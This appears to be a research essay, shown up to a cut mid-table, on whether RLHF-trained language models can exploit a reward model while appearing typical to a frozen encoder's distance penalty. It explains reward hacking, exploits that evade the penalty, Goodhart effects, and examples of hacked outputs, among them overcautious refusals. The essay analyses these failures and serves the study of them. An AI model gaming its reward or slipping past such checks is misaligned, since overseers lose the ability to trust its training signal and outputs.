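# Can a language model learn to exploit its reward model while looking normal to a frozen text encoder?

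## How a distance penalty is added to reward training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model is trained to predict which one they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, and long training against it tends to produce bad answers that score well. One proposed safeguard lowers the reward for unusual answers. A separate network, a text encoder whose parameters stay fixed ("frozen"), turns each answer into a vector, and the reward falls as that vector gets farther from the vectors of ordinary answers. It is an open question whether training can still find answers that the reward model overrates but whose vectors are close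 to those of ordinary answers.

### From human comparisons to a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example dialogues until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect human comparisons between responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model respond to a set of prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The language model being trained is called the policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of response y to prompt x.

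Most reward models start as language models too. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, its features h(x,y), and a small linear layer on top, the reward head, adds them up with learned weights:

r(x,y) = w·h(x,y) + b

Training fits these scores to the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

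A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. The comparisons also cover a limited range of text, so fitting the reward model to them does little to constrain its scores for responses unlike those it was fitted on.

Developers therefore rarely maximize r alone. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems also subtract a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀. The penalty is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses that the policy writes. It is large when the policy often writes text that the starting model would almost never have written.

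### Overoptimization

Overoptimization, or reward hacking, is continuing to train a model after its true quality has stopped rising with the learned reward. True quality is whatever the reward is meant to measure, and experiments estimate it with human judges, a strong model or a benchmark.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The learned reward kept rising through 200 training steps, but the score on MindEval, an external benchmark of mental health support conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The steepest decline was in MindEval's rating of whether replies sound natural and free of templates, which fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52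 late in training. Over the same run, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The argument for penalizing unusual text is that reward models are less accurate on it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the responses from an RLHF run by whether they contained any token (a word or piece of a word) with zero probability under the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. They paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model ranked the pair the same way as a stronger "gold" model standing in for human judgement. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the responses stayed within the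 training distribution and 58.10% when they left it; guessing would give 50%. Responses outside the distribution also became more common during training. A penalty that keeps the policy near familiar text should therefore keep it where the reward model is more accurate, although the reward model still ranked almost a quarter of the pairs there incorrectly.

### Turning text into distances

A sentence encoder is a neural network, usually a pretrained transformer, that maps a text to a vector of fixed length. For example, *Trust The Typical* (2026) detects unusual text using vectors of 1,024 numbers from the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

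Such encoders commonly learn by contrast. Their developers gather pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two paraphrases, and mix them with unrelated texts. If u is the vector of one text and v that of its partner, training lowers

−log [ exp(cos(u,v)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(u,vⱼ)/τ) ],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the sum runs over the partner and the unrelated texts, and τ is a small constant. The loss falls when partners point in similar directions and unrelated texts in different ones. Distance between vectors then tracks differences in topic and meaning, as far as the training pairs captured them. It does not track quality, and an encoder can place texts that differ in important ways close together.

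These vectors suit outlier detection because the detector requires no examples of bad text, only a reference set of ordinary responses. The outlier score measures how far a new vector z lies from the encoded reference set, and there are several ways to compute it.

Cosine distance to the centre of the reference set, whose mean vector is μ, is

d(z) = 1 − (z·μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖).

The cosine distance between z and μ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A single centre describes the reference set badly if the set falls into clusters, such as recipes and legal advice. Nearest-neighbour distance works better in that case. It scales all vectors to length 1 and takes the distance from z to the k-th closest member of the reference set, so a response near either cluster gets a low score.

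Mahalanobis distance keeps a single mean but takes account of how much the reference set varies in each direction. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the set, its square is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, the reference set has mean (0, 0), each coordinate has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The ordinary points form a narrow band along the diagonal, with variance 1.8 along the band and 0.2 across it. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean. The point (1, 1) lies along the band, so D² = 2/1.8 and D is about 1.05. The point (1, −1) lies across it, so D² = 2/0.2 = 10 and D is about 3.16. The second score is three times the first because ordinary points vary much less across the band than along it.

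### The penalized objective

The encoder-distance penalty multiplies an outlier score by a weight λ and subtracts it from the learned reward. With E for the encoder and d for the chosen distance, training looks for the policy that maximizes

𝔼[ r(x,y) − λ·d(E(x,y)) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation 𝔼 is over prompts x and the policy's responses y, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. This objective is an instance of a general form Lambert gives for regularized RLHF, the reward minus λ times a regularizer.

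In the basic arrangement, training changes only the policy. The reward model, the encoder, the reference set with its μ and Σ, the starting model π₀, and the values of λ and β all stay fixed. The training algorithm samples a response, receives one number for it, and shifts probability towards responses with better numbers, so it needs no access to the encoder's internals. The policy can still learn to exploit regularities in the encoder, just as it exploits those in the reward model, because both contribute to that number.

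The KL penalty compares probabilities of token sequences, and *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this kind of divergence can be large even between outputs that mean nearly the same thing. Rewording an answer may therefore raise the KL penalty a good deal and the encoder penalty hardly at all. An encoder penalty can leave the policy more room than a KL penalty does to improve its wording, but also to adopt wording that the reward model scores too highly.

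### Why use a frozen general-purpose encoder

Distances could also be computed from the reward model's own features, as in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). The main argument for a separate encoder is that its errors should differ from the reward model's. The encoder was never trained on the preference comparisons, so a quirk in them that inflates a score does not directly affect the distance. The errors are only partly independent, since both networks usually start from language models pretrained on similar text.

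Another argument is that fine-tuning a network on comparisons strengthens the features that predict preference and may weaken others that would have marked a text as odd. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found that the features most useful for classification can differ from those most useful for detecting outliers. In an image classifier with 512 feature directions, the nine with the most variance gave 94.1% accuracy, and the other 503 gave 20.5%. But in detecting outlier images, the 503 reached an AUROC of 0.94, as good as the full set, while the nine reached 0.88. (AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random ordinary item; 0.5 is guessing.) This result only partly supports the argument, because the classifier had kept the outlier information even though its task hardly used it.

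Direct comparisons on text give mixed results. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared outlier scores from the pretrained language model RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. In one test, the ordinary text was newsgroup posts and the outliers were sentence pairs from a logical-inference dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the ordinary posts, the best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8% of the outliers, while the pretrained model accepted none. However, fine-tuning improved detection when the ordinary text and outliers were different categories from one news collection. It raised the AUROC from 0.816 to 0.925 for nearest-neighbour distance and from 0.550 to 0.877 for Mahalanobis distance.

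The news result is more relevant to RLHF. A policy's outputs and its reference set are answers to the same prompts in the same language, so an exploit that stays on topic is closer to a shift within a domain than to a change of domain. On the news shift, which was within a domain, the frozen features did little better than guessing under Mahalanobis distance.

Larger models have narrowed the gap. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to averaged features of the frozen language model Qwen3-4B. On CLINC150, which tests whether a system can spot requests outside a known list of intents, this scored 0.903, while the best fine-tuned system scored 0.821. On a test that separates film-review sentences from other corpora, it scored 0.951, while the best fine-tuned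 system scored 0.981. The fine-tuned systems used BERT, a much older model, so the CLINC150 lead may owe more to the newer model than to leaving it frozen. With frozen BERT, the same distance scored 0.791 on CLINC150 and 0.965 on the film-review test, below the best of the three fine-tuned systems but above the weakest on both.

Research on detecting AI-written text offers some indirect evidence that frozen features generalize well. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a linear classifier on features from a model that was never fine-tuned achieved 76% of a fine-tuned detector's above-chance performance on text from unseen generators. When both had the same training data, the fully fine-tuned detector still performed better on four of five architectures.

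Even a specialized outlier score's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier methods by learning how to combine the vectors of individual tokens. At a 95% true positive rate, its reported false positive rate was 4.67% on a summarization benchmark and 70.37% on English-French translation. A developer could not assume that a score that works on one set of prompts would work on another.

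The simplest argument for a distance penalty is that it takes little compute. Estimating μ and Σ takes one pass over the reference set, and each response then needs one pass through the encoder. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters adds little to the compute needed to train a policy with 35 billion.

### What the penalty cannot remove

A response can be high or low in outlier score, learned reward, and true quality. The penalty acts differently on the eight combinations.

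| Learned reward | True quality | Low outlier score | High outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Good, familiar answer; training favours it | Good but unusual answer; the penalty discourages it |
| High | Low | Typical-looking exploit; the penalty barely touches it | Conspicuous exploit; a large enough λ removes it |
| Low | High | Good answer that the reward model underrates; the penalty does not help it | Underrated and unusual answer; the penalty makes matters worse |
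| Low | Low | Ordinary bad answer; its low reward discourages it | Strange bad answer; reward and penalty both discourage it |

A typical-looking exploit is a response with a low outlier score, a high learned reward and low true quality. With λ = 0.5, a conspicuous exploit with a learned reward of 6 and a distance of 8 scores 2, so it loses to a good ordinary answer with a reward of 4 and a distance of 1, which scores 3.5. A typical-looking exploit with a reward of 6 and a distance of 1 scores 5.5 and beats both. Raising λ does not reduce its 2-point lead over the ordinary answer, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from any two responses at the same distance.

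*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes two hacked replies from policies trained on the raw learned reward. One policy, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, produced a stream of technical and celestial vocabulary with almost no meaning. On a standard benchmark, training of this kind left the policy with a win rate of 0.1% against its starting model. Another policy, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, wrote fluently about beaches, snorkelling and spas but never compared the prices. An encoder would probably place the chip-design reply far from ordinary answers and the Caribbean reply among them, though Fu and colleagues did not measure encoder distances.

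The counselling run also shows that a penalty that scores responses one at a time does not measure how often a pattern recurs. Baldo and colleagues note that opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless in itself but becomes a fault when most replies do it. Closeness to familiar text also does not guarantee a reliable reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which measured cosine distance in a reward model's own features, found that more conservatively trained policies wrote responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but uncertainty about the reward of those responses increased.

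No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy with RLHF under a penalty for distance in a frozen sentence encoder's space, then tests for typical-looking exploits. The closest papers each differ in an essential way. *Output-Space Search* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a frozen encoder, but rewards text for reaching a chosen target in the encoder's space. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a distance that reflects how similar individual tokens are in meaning. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* compares representations of whole sequences, but takes them from the language model's own final layer and trains on a fixed set of preferences.

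## A worked model of how the penalty itself can fail

A small mathematical model can partly stand in for the missing experiment. It has one real improvement, one exploit and an encoder that detects only one of them. Exact formulas give its best policies. The model illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

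In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them to control the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four variants, which often occur together.

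Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, the options with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a positive error, so their G is lower than M suggests. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post that introduced the four variants, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. A random seven-foot person is probably worse at basketball than the best player, who is 6′3″. Every inexact proxy has this effect, but it is mild, because the option with the highest M is still the best guess.

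Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high values of the proxy arise in conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The relationship may fail because the proxy is a simplification that works only over the range where it was fitted, or it may fail because the underlying process changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard leads away from them. Garrabrant recommends regularization against it. This is the theoretical case for penalizing distance from ordinary responses.

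In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative. The same could happen with an outlier score. Ordinary answers share vocabulary and phrasing because they address the same questions, but a policy can copy both without answering the question.

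Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the proxy. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of it, an incentive leads the agent to raise the metric through a cause that the regulator had not observed or that had previously been constant. Reinforcement learning can have the same result without any intent, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including features that hardly varied in the human comparisons.

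The encoder-distance penalty is meant to correct extremal Goodhart in the reward model. But the outlier score is also a proxy for whether a response lies where the reward model is accurate, and training optimizes that score along with the reward. Here, a "second-order Goodhart effect" means the failure of a corrective penalty for this reason. The term has no settled definition. For example, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, an essay on management, applies "second-order" to measures one step removed from the outcome people care about.

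The closest older idea is in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If a search settles on an option and its designers add a penalty to exclude it, the search may move to the most similar option that does not trigger the penalty. According to the article, this is likely when the domain is too rich for the designers to describe every nearby option and the system has no complete specification of what is valuable. Possible answers to a prompt form such a rich domain, because there are too many for anyone to check.

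Arbital favours whitelisting, which means approving some categories of action instead of banning others. A penalty on distance from a reference set resembles a whitelist more than a list of banned behaviours. The penalty in effect approves everything the encoder places near the reference set, so the encoder determines how wide the whitelist is.

### A model with two features

Suppose that responses to a prompt differ in only two features, a and b. Feature a might be how thoroughly an answer covers the question, and b how far it overstates its certainty. Under the starting policy the two are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned reward and the true quality are

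r = a + b and q = a − 0.5b.

The reward model is right about a and wrong about b. The encoder registers only a, and the outlier score is a², the squared Mahalanobis distance when a is the only thing that varies. Training therefore maximizes

𝔼[a + b − λa²] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the reward including any encoder penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With normal starting distributions this gives

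π(a,b) ∝ exp[ −a²/2 − b²/2 + (a + b − λa²)/β ].

Completing the square shows that feature a is still normal, with mean 1/(β + 2λ) and variance β/(β + 2λ). Feature b has mean 1/β and variance 1 for any λ. The table gives results for β = 0.1. The starting policy's average true quality is 0.

| Penalty | Mean of a | Mean of b | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
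| λ = 0.05, encoder registers a | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| λ = 1, encoder registers a | 0.48 | 10 | 10.48 | −4.52 |
| λ = 1, encoder registers b | 10 | 0.48 | 10.48 | 9.76 |

A penalty weight of only 0.05 removes all the benefit of training, and larger weights make the policy worse than the starting model. The same penalty nearly doubles true quality if the encoder registers b instead of a.

A developer could not distinguish the two policies with λ = 1 by their training statistics. Both have an average learned reward of 10.48 and an average outlier score of 0.27. The starting policy's average outlier score is 1, so both appear more typical than it does.

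With β fixed, the penalty does not enlarge the exploit. It does harm by suppressing the improvement that had outweighed the exploit, and the policy ends up closer to the starting model, at a KL of about 51 instead of 100. Some developers instead adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target, and the penalty then does enlarge the exploit. Take a fixed KL budget of 50 and, for simplicity, hold both variances at 1. The KL is then half the sum of the squared means, so the means must satisfy

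m_a² + m_b² = 100,

and the best choice on that circle satisfies 1/m_a − 1/m_b = 2λ.

| λ | Mean of a | Mean of b | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| 0.1 | 3.27 | 9.45 | −1.46 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 9.99 | −4.52 |
| Limit as λ grows | 0 | 10 | −5 |

As λ grows, the exploit rises from 7.07 to 10. A larger λ penalizes moving a more heavily, so training uses the allowed KL divergence to move b, which the encoder does not detect.

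The encoder penalty also changes the course of training. Suppose β is again 0.1, the variances stay at 1, and training moves each mean at a rate equal to the slope of the objective. Without the encoder penalty, true quality rises steadily to 5. With λ = 1, it rises briefly to about 0.08 and then falls to −4.5, a pattern typical of overoptimization. At the start, a is near 0 and the encoder penalty has almost no slope, so both features grow at the same rate. Then a levels off while b continues to grow.

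Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain such curves by the angle between the true and proxy rewards, treated as vectors. They trained agents on pairs of rewards in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, and in 19.3% of experiments the true reward rose and then fell. A larger angle made a fall more likely. In the two-feature model, the learned reward is at 72° to true quality. A strong penalty on feature *a* leaves only *b* to optimize, which is at 117° to true quality, while a strong penalty on *b* leaves only *a*, which is at 27°. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. In the two-feature model with λ = 1, even perfectly timed stopping would gain only 0.08.

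### Closeness in the encoder's space

The two-feature encoder is an extreme case of a general limit. Let π_E be the distribution of vectors that the encoder produces from the policy's responses, and π₀_E the same for the starting policy. The data-processing inequality states that

KL(π_E ‖ π₀_E) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL between two policies is the sum of two non-negative parts. The first is the KL between their distributions of vectors. The second is the average KL between their choices among texts that share a vector, which can't be detected from the vectors. If two policies are close, their distributions of vectors must be close too, but when the encoder gives different texts the same vector, policies can be far apart even if their distributions of vectors are close. In the two-feature model with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the policies are 51.2 nats apart (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms),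 but their distributions of a are only 1.2 nats apart.

Real encoders may not give different texts exactly the same vector. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the last-token vector of a left-to-right language model almost surely differs for every text. In that case the inequality becomes an equality, but this does little to help a distance penalty. The penalty depends on how far apart vectors are, so two very different texts with nearly identical vectors get nearly the same penalty. Mean pooling discards more information because it averages the vectors of all the tokens, so texts whose token vectors have the same average but a different spread get the same vector.

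Kornhardt and colleagues also show that scores based on a frozen model can miss real changes in text. They replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts and compared the altered texts with the originals using MAUVE, a common measure of the difference between two collections of text. MAUVE did not detect the change when it used last-token vectors.

The penalty averages a score computed separately for each response, so it does not use all the information in the vectors. In the two-feature model, the variance of a falls from 1 to 0.05, and the average outlier score improves as the responses crowd together. Kornhardt and colleagues found a similar weakness in generative perplexity, which measures how predictable each text is to a reference model. The perplexity score improved as they replaced more of a sample with copies of one text.

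Image generation has a parallel problem with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a common metric that compares generated and real images in the feature space of a frozen classifier. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) selected generated images so that the classifier's top labels occurred as often as they did among 50,000 real images. This lowered FID by about 10% without perceptibly changing the images. The selection was deliberate, but such a shift would also raise the reward of a model trained with the distance as a penalty.

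### Rare responses with very large errors

Large errors require a large KL divergence in the two-feature model, because moving the mean of a standard normal feature to 10 takes 10²/2 = 50 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the required divergence can fall almost to zero when the error has a heavy tail. In the paper, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

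Their proof gives a small share of the probability, c/t, to responses whose error exceeds t. The average error rises by at least about c, and the KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(X > t) ],

which shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, suppose that P(X > t) = 1/t³ under the starting policy. A policy that devotes 1% of its responses to errors above 1,000 gains more than 10 in average reward at a cost of 0.15 nats. Devoting one response in 100,000 to errors above a million also gains more than 10 and costs about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the other responses stay the same, so average utility hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart": the learned reward can rise without limit while the policy is no better than the starting model.

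The results are much better when the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed. If utility has no upper bound, the best policy's average utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reports a similar split. Normally distributed errors cause only a weak Goodhart effect, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher proxy score goes with a lower goal value among the top-scoring options.

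The encoder-distance penalty on each rare response is λd, where d is the response's outlier score. In Kwa and colleagues' construction, these responses make up a fraction c/t of the total, so the average penalty is cλd/t. This average becomes negligible as t grows unless d grows at least in proportion to the error.

If the error is the feature b and the encoder gives it an outlier score of b², the condition holds. The error then contributes b − λb² to the penalized reward. This contribution never exceeds 1/(4λ), so the upper tail is gone. If the error lies in a direction that the encoder doesn't detect, d stays at its ordinary level and the penalty does not prevent the catastrophe.

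Some distances fail even when the encoder detects the error. Cosine distance is at most 2, as is nearest-neighbour distance between vectors of length 1. With λ = 1, a penalty based on either distance would subtract at most 0.02 from the gain of more than 10 in the 1% example. An unbounded distance or a cap on the learned reward would be safer against this kind of error.

It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimization method used to attack language models. The best sequence was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.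 The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it could have missed some that are easier to exploit.

Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed overoptimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility depend on each other. They do in the two-feature model, where the error is 1.5b and true quality includes −0.5b, so increasing b raises the error and lowers quality.

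The dependence on β matters more with the encoder penalty, which can reverse the effect of lowering β. Without the penalty, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises true quality from 5 to 50. With λ = 1 and an encoder that registers only a, the same change lowers it from −4.5 to −49.5.

If b were harmless instead, so that q = a, true quality with the penalty would be 1/(β + 2λ). The penalty would limit the gain from training to 0.5 at λ = 1, but it could not make the policy worse than the starting model. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on the same mathematics, makes the corresponding point that, without a penalty, selecting for high proxy values cannot do worse than chance on average if the error is independent of the goal.

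### No fixed penalty gives a complete guarantee

Changing the encoder, the distance or λ cannot in general make the penalized reward completely safe to maximize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no policy change that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. It proves that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward or one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The penalized reward r − λd is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so the result applies with any frozen encoder.

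A penalized reward can rank individual responses correctly and still favor a worse policy. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3 and penalized rewards of 0, 2 and 3, so both scales put them in the same order. A policy that chooses between the worst and best responses by tossing a coin averages 1.5 on both scales. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true quality of 1 and a penalized reward of 2. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the penalized reward but lowers true quality.

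The theorem still applies when the set is restricted to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, but not when the set is finite. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. This exception offers little reassurance about language models, because their probabilities vary continuously during training.

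Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts any loss of true reward, however small, and any pair of policies, however unlikely training is to reach them. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is less worrying because, for example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest studying weaker definitions that ignore small losses or count how many policies the proxy ranks wrongly.

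### When making exploits harder to find is enough

A developer could accept the theorem and still defend the penalty. Training does not explore every policy, so a penalty could be useful just by making exploits harder to find than real improvements. The two-feature model supports this defence when the encoder is sufficiently more sensitive to the exploit than to the improvement.

Let the outlier score be s_a·a² + s_b·b², where s_a and s_b are the encoder's sensitivities to the two features. The best means are then 1/(β + 2λs_a) and 1/(β + 2λs_b). If the sensitivities are equal, the outlier penalty has exactly the same effect on the means as a stronger KL penalty (a larger β).

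For policies at the same KL, with variances held at 1, a penalty raises true quality whenever s_b is greater than s_a. If β stays fixed instead, the penalty also reduces the total amount of optimization, so a small penalty helps only if s_b is more than twice s_a.

For example, with β = 0.1, s_a = 1, s_b = 4 and λ = 0.01, the means are 8.33 and 5.56, and true quality is 5.56. The KL is about 50, and an unpenalized policy at that KL has a true quality of 3.54. At β = 0.1 the unpenalized policy reaches 5, but its KL is twice as large. If λ is too large, the penalty also suppresses the improvement and the advantage disappears. True quality falls back to 5 at λ = 0.025 and to 0.41 at λ = 1.

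The case for the penalty is stronger when there are many exploits. Suppose the learned reward adds up one improvement and 100 exploit features, each of which lowers true quality by half its value. With a KL budget of 50, every feature rises to about 1, and true quality is −48.8. Now suppose the encoder registers 99 of the exploits and a very large λ removes them. The improvement and the remaining exploit both rise to 7.07, and true quality is 3.54. The missed exploit is seven times larger than before, but the policy is much better overall. If the encoder also registers the improvement, the penalty removes that too. The remaining exploit then rises to 10 and true quality is −5, which is worse than the starting model but far better than the result without the penalty.

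The assumption that a and b vary independently is unfavourable to the penalty, because in real text an answer that overstates its certainty may also differ in ways that the encoder registers. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8 under the starting policy, the penalty also restrains b, even when the encoder registers only a. With β = 0.1, a penalty of λ = 1 reduces the mean of b from 18 to 4.3, but true quality still falls from 9 to −1.3 because the penalty suppresses a even more.

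The model also treats the sensitivities as constants, but they depend on the encoder and the exploit. Developers could estimate them by adding either a known exploit or a real improvement to responses and measuring how much each edit changes the outlier score.

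## Penalties measured inside the reward model

In the published experiments closest to an encoder-distance penalty, the penalty depends on distance in the reward model's own features. These experiments provide the best direct evidence that penalizing unusual responses can reduce reward hacking. Unlike in the frozen-encoder arrangement, the reward and the distance depend on the same vector, so a response with an extreme reward must lie some distance from the reference set, although that distance may be too small to notice.

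### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *InfoRM* that reward models overfit to features that merely accompany preferred answers, such as length. Their reward model, also named InfoRM, limits this with an information bottleneck, a layer that restricts how much information about a response can reach the reward. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* takes a related approach to length and other biases.

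For each response, a language model with an extra output layer produces a mean m and a variance v for each bottleneck feature. InfoRM draws a feature vector s from the normal distribution with those means and variances, and a small neural network g turns s into the reward. If people preferred response y₁ to y₂, training raises

log σ(g(s₁) − g(s₂)) − α·(K₁ + K₂).

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry term. K₁ and K₂ measure how far the feature distributions of the two responses are from a standard normal distribution, and α sets the price of that difference. For one response, K is the sum over features of

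½(m² + v − 1 − log v).

A feature with m = 0 and v = 1 for every response incurs no penalty and carries no information. Training therefore favors keeping a feature only if it improves preference prediction enough to outweigh its penalty. K is a KL divergence that constrains the reward model's features, and it is separate from the KL penalty on the policy.

The bottleneck mainly helps on unfamiliar comparisons. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a 2025 extension of the work, InfoRM built on Llama2-7B ranked 68.7% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 64.9% for an ordinary reward model. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic-Helpful, one of the training datasets, the two were almost equal, at 73.7% and 73.6%.

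### Hacked responses as outliers

The 2025 work also measured the Mahalanobis distance, in the bottleneck space, from the set of the starting model's responses to each response by a trained policy. GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. The policies were built on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the prompts came from 15 datasets. In every case, the hacked responses had much larger distances than the others.

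Policies trained on an ordinary reward model produced especially clear outliers. InfoRM was used only to measure their responses, so training did not push these policies to keep the distance low. The result shows that the distance can detect hacking by policies that were not trained to reduce it, which is easier than detecting hacking by policies that were.

The labels also cover only familiar kinds of hacking. In one of the researchers' examples, an answer about soil for cactuses gives sensible advice on drainage and acidity, wishes the reader luck, and then continues with instructions for moving succulents outdoors. A concise answer with an invented source or a confident factual error would match none of the three descriptions, so GPT-4 would probably label it normal even if the reward model overrated it.

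The researchers found that responses with certain known faults are usually outliers. They did not search for hacked responses close to the reference set, so this does not show that responses near it are free of exploits.

### Training with the penalty

The researchers turned the distance into a penalty, which they call IBL, for information-bottleneck latent regularization. With D(s) as the Mahalanobis distance of the bottleneck vector, training maximizes

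𝔼[r(x,y) − λ·D(s)],

without a KL penalty. The distance is not squared.

The main experiments used the same four base models. The researchers fine-tuned each one on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and fitted the reward models to two preference datasets, Anthropic-Helpful and Anthropic-Harmless. They then trained the policies on roughly equal numbers of prompts from each dataset. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, judging each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

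With Llama2-7B and Anthropic-Harmless prompts, the policy trained with IBL won 39.2% of comparisons against the policy trained on InfoRM alone, tied 44.5% and lost 16.3%. The table gives the IBL policy's wins and losses for all four models, against InfoRM alone and against InfoRM with a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Base model | IBL against no penalty, helpful prompts | IBL against no penalty, harmless prompts | IBL against KL, helpful prompts | IBL against KL, harmless prompts |
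|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% to 24.2% | 39.2% to 16.3% | 57.0% to 13.0% | 30.0% to 24.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% to 20.8% | 43.6% to 17.9% | 62.4% to 16.8% | 32.0% to 26.0% |
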